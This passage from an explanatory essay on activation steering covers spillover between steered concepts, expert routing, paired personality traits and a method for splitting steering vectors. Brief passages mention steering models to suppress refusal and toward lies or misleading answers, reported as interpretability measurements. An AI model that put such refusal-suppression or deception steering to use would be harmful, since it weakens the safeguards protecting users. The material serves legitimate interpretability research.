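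Similarity predicted the average pattern in the activations, but not which concepts would move most. The movement had little effect on the texts. In the smaller model, steering raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words, and a language model that compared steered and unsteered texts did not rate the steered ones as more about the parent.

The vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.7 when Gangloff built them by subtracting general mathematical text. Subtracting the average over all concepts instead removed the component they shared. The table shows how far adding the parent's vector moved the parent and child concepts, in standard deviations.

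| Model | Vector | Parent | Child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | With common part | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| 7 billion parameters | Common part removed | +0.05 | −0.07 |
| 32 billion parameters | With common part | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| 32 billion parameters | Common part removed | +0.20 | +0.05 |

Removing the common part eliminated most of the spillover in both models. The larger model kept about three quarters of the intended effect, but the smaller one lost most of it. The comparison may exaggerate the change. If the measuring vectors also contained the common part at first, parent and child would have moved together partly because of how they were measured.

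On simple prompts unrelated to the concepts, such as how many seconds are in a week, removing the common part strengthened the intended effect in both models. At high strength, the common part mostly produced connecting words such as "So", "Therefore" and "Let". It reflected the style of mathematical writing and had little to do with any particular concept, so removing it often helped.

Co-occurrence explains much of the remaining similarity between the concepts. Gangloff computed a second set of vectors from the words in the texts alone, ignoring their order. These vectors reflected how closely two concepts were related at least as well as the activation vectors did. After Gangloff subtracted what the words could predict, the similarity between the activation vectors no longer tracked how closely the concepts were related.

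A measure of overlap failed altogether in a study of *expert routing*. Some language models have many small networks, called experts, in every layer and send each token to only a few of them. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) found which experts a model with 128 per layer used most for words about a topic. They then made the model favor those experts while it wrote about something else. Unlike adding a vector, this changes which parts of the model run without changing their inputs.

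Favoring the religion experts increased religious words more than words about any other topic, and favoring the money experts did the same for words about money. Among weaker topics, favoring the nature experts lowered the odds of nature words by about a third and multiplied the odds of religious words by about five. Favoring the law experts increased religious words about as much as legal ones. The number of experts two topics shared did not predict how much favoring one topic's experts increased the other topic's words.

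Some behaviors may respond to almost any disturbance, which would help explain the leakage into religion. Religion was also the easiest to steer of the nine topics that Athmaram and colleagues tested. How much a behavior changes would then depend on its own sensitivity as well as its overlap with the target. However, these changes were in next-token probabilities, and topic steering hardly altered the text the model wrote.

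### Steering two traits together

Another way to look for entanglement is to steer toward two behaviors at once. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) did this in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* for all 171 pairs of 19 personality traits in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding both vectors at the highest strength they used. They had a language model score each trait from 0 to 100 and compared the scores with those from steering toward one trait at a time.

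They called three traits *natural* because the model already expressed them strongly, and the other 16 *steerable*. They classed an outcome as *constructive* if both traits scored at least 50 and neither lost more than 20 points, *dominant* if only one lost more than 20, and *destructive* if both did.

| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
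| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |

All 40 destructive pairs joined two steerable traits. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model's defaults act as anchors, meaning that a natural trait can suppress its partner but the two don't collapse together. However, all 48 mixed pairs involve one of the same three natural traits, so the pattern could be peculiar to those three.

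Adding two strong steering vectors can also cause trouble without any special interaction between the traits. If two vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.6, adding both moves the activation 1.6 along each of them, which may overshoot. If the cosine is −0.6, the vectors partly cancel and the activation moves only 0.4 along each. Very similar and strongly opposed traits could therefore both produce destructive pairs. The researchers did not test random vectors of the same length, so some of the 40 failures may have happened only because the total push was too large. But the results show that the model's starting behavior also matters, and the angle between two vectors doesn't measure that.

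### Is spillover symmetric?

There are several reasons to doubt that a push toward misleading answers affects denial as much as an equal push toward denial affects misleading answers. The effects would be equal if the cosine similarity between the two behaviors determined spillover, because cosine similarity is the same in either order.

The output may respond to a different direction from the one the developer adds. Suppose the push toward misleading answers is (1, 0) and the push toward denial is (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. Suppose the later layers produce misleading answers in proportion to the first number in the activation and denials in proportion to the second. The push toward denial then raises misleading answers by 0.6, but the push toward misleading answers doesn't affect denials.

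Steering can also replace one behavior with a similar one. In the earlier illustration with three zones on a line, two pushes in the same direction (cosine similarity of 1) had opposite side effects. Steering to the average lie lowered the share of misleading answers from 30% to 7%, while steering to the average misleading answer raised the share of lies from 1% to 7%.

The measured side effects also depend on which behavior is steered. In the table from Siu and colleagues, suppressing refusal changed bias by 2.8 points and hallucination by 3.2, while reducing bias changed refusal by 0.7 and reducing hallucination changed it by 0.8. These differences don't settle whether the entanglement itself is uneven, because refusal steering was much more effective. The models also refused more than 95% of harmful requests before steering, so an intervention that made them refuse more could hardly have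 changed the score. For bias and hallucination, where steering either one worked modestly, the two figures are closer, at 2.2 and 2.9.

Gangloff's results on mathematical concepts show that a relation can be one-sided without the vectors reflecting it. Every abelian group is a group, but not every group is abelian, so texts about abelian groups should score higher on "group" than texts about groups score on "abelian group". Across 520 such pairs and four models, this happened only 54% to 59% of the time, which was not reliably above chance. The difference-in-averages vectors, built from texts about each concept, did not capture the difference even though the models represented it. A linear probe could tell whether an object belonged to a concept or only to its parent, with an AUROC of about 0.85 in the smaller model and 0.98 in the larger one.

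A fair test of symmetry would use vectors of equal length, measure changes in log-odds and divide each spillover by the effect on the target. Kozlowski and Boutyline used vectors of equal length. They also steered along every scale and measured all the others, so their data could show whether, for example, steering toward beauty affects softness as much as steering toward softness affects beauty.

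### Separating an entangled vector

Hiramatsu and colleagues developed a method for splitting a steering vector into parts and removing the unwanted ones. Subtracting one direction from another requires the developer to know in advance which behavior to protect. Their method, Steering Vector Dissection, looks for the parts first:

1. They collect activations for every token in two sets of answers, such as unsafe and safe ones.
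2. They pair each activation from the unsafe set with the most similar one from the safe set and subtract, which leaves mainly the difference in context.
3. They train a sparse autoencoder on these differences to break them down into a small set of directions.
4. They steer the model along each direction, and a language model describes how the answers change.
5. They keep the directions that are relevant, whose descriptions hold up on new instructions, and that other language models judge to be distinct.

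They applied it to medical answers contrasted with general ones, and to unsafe answers contrasted with safe ones, in two models and at two depths. The parts had distinguishable effects. The "unsafe" vector included parts related to rejection, and removing them changed the model's behavior selectively. Co-occurrence is a likely cause, because safe and unsafe answers to a dangerous request can differ in whether they refuse as well as in content.

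The result supports the view that some steering vectors are mixtures that a developer can edit. It is less clear whether the method could separate very similar behaviors. Language models labeled the parts, chose which to keep, and discarded those whose descriptions were too alike, so a direction for misleading answers and one for tact might not both be kept. The parts also don't have to be perpendicular, so removing one can remove some of another, with the loss calculated above.
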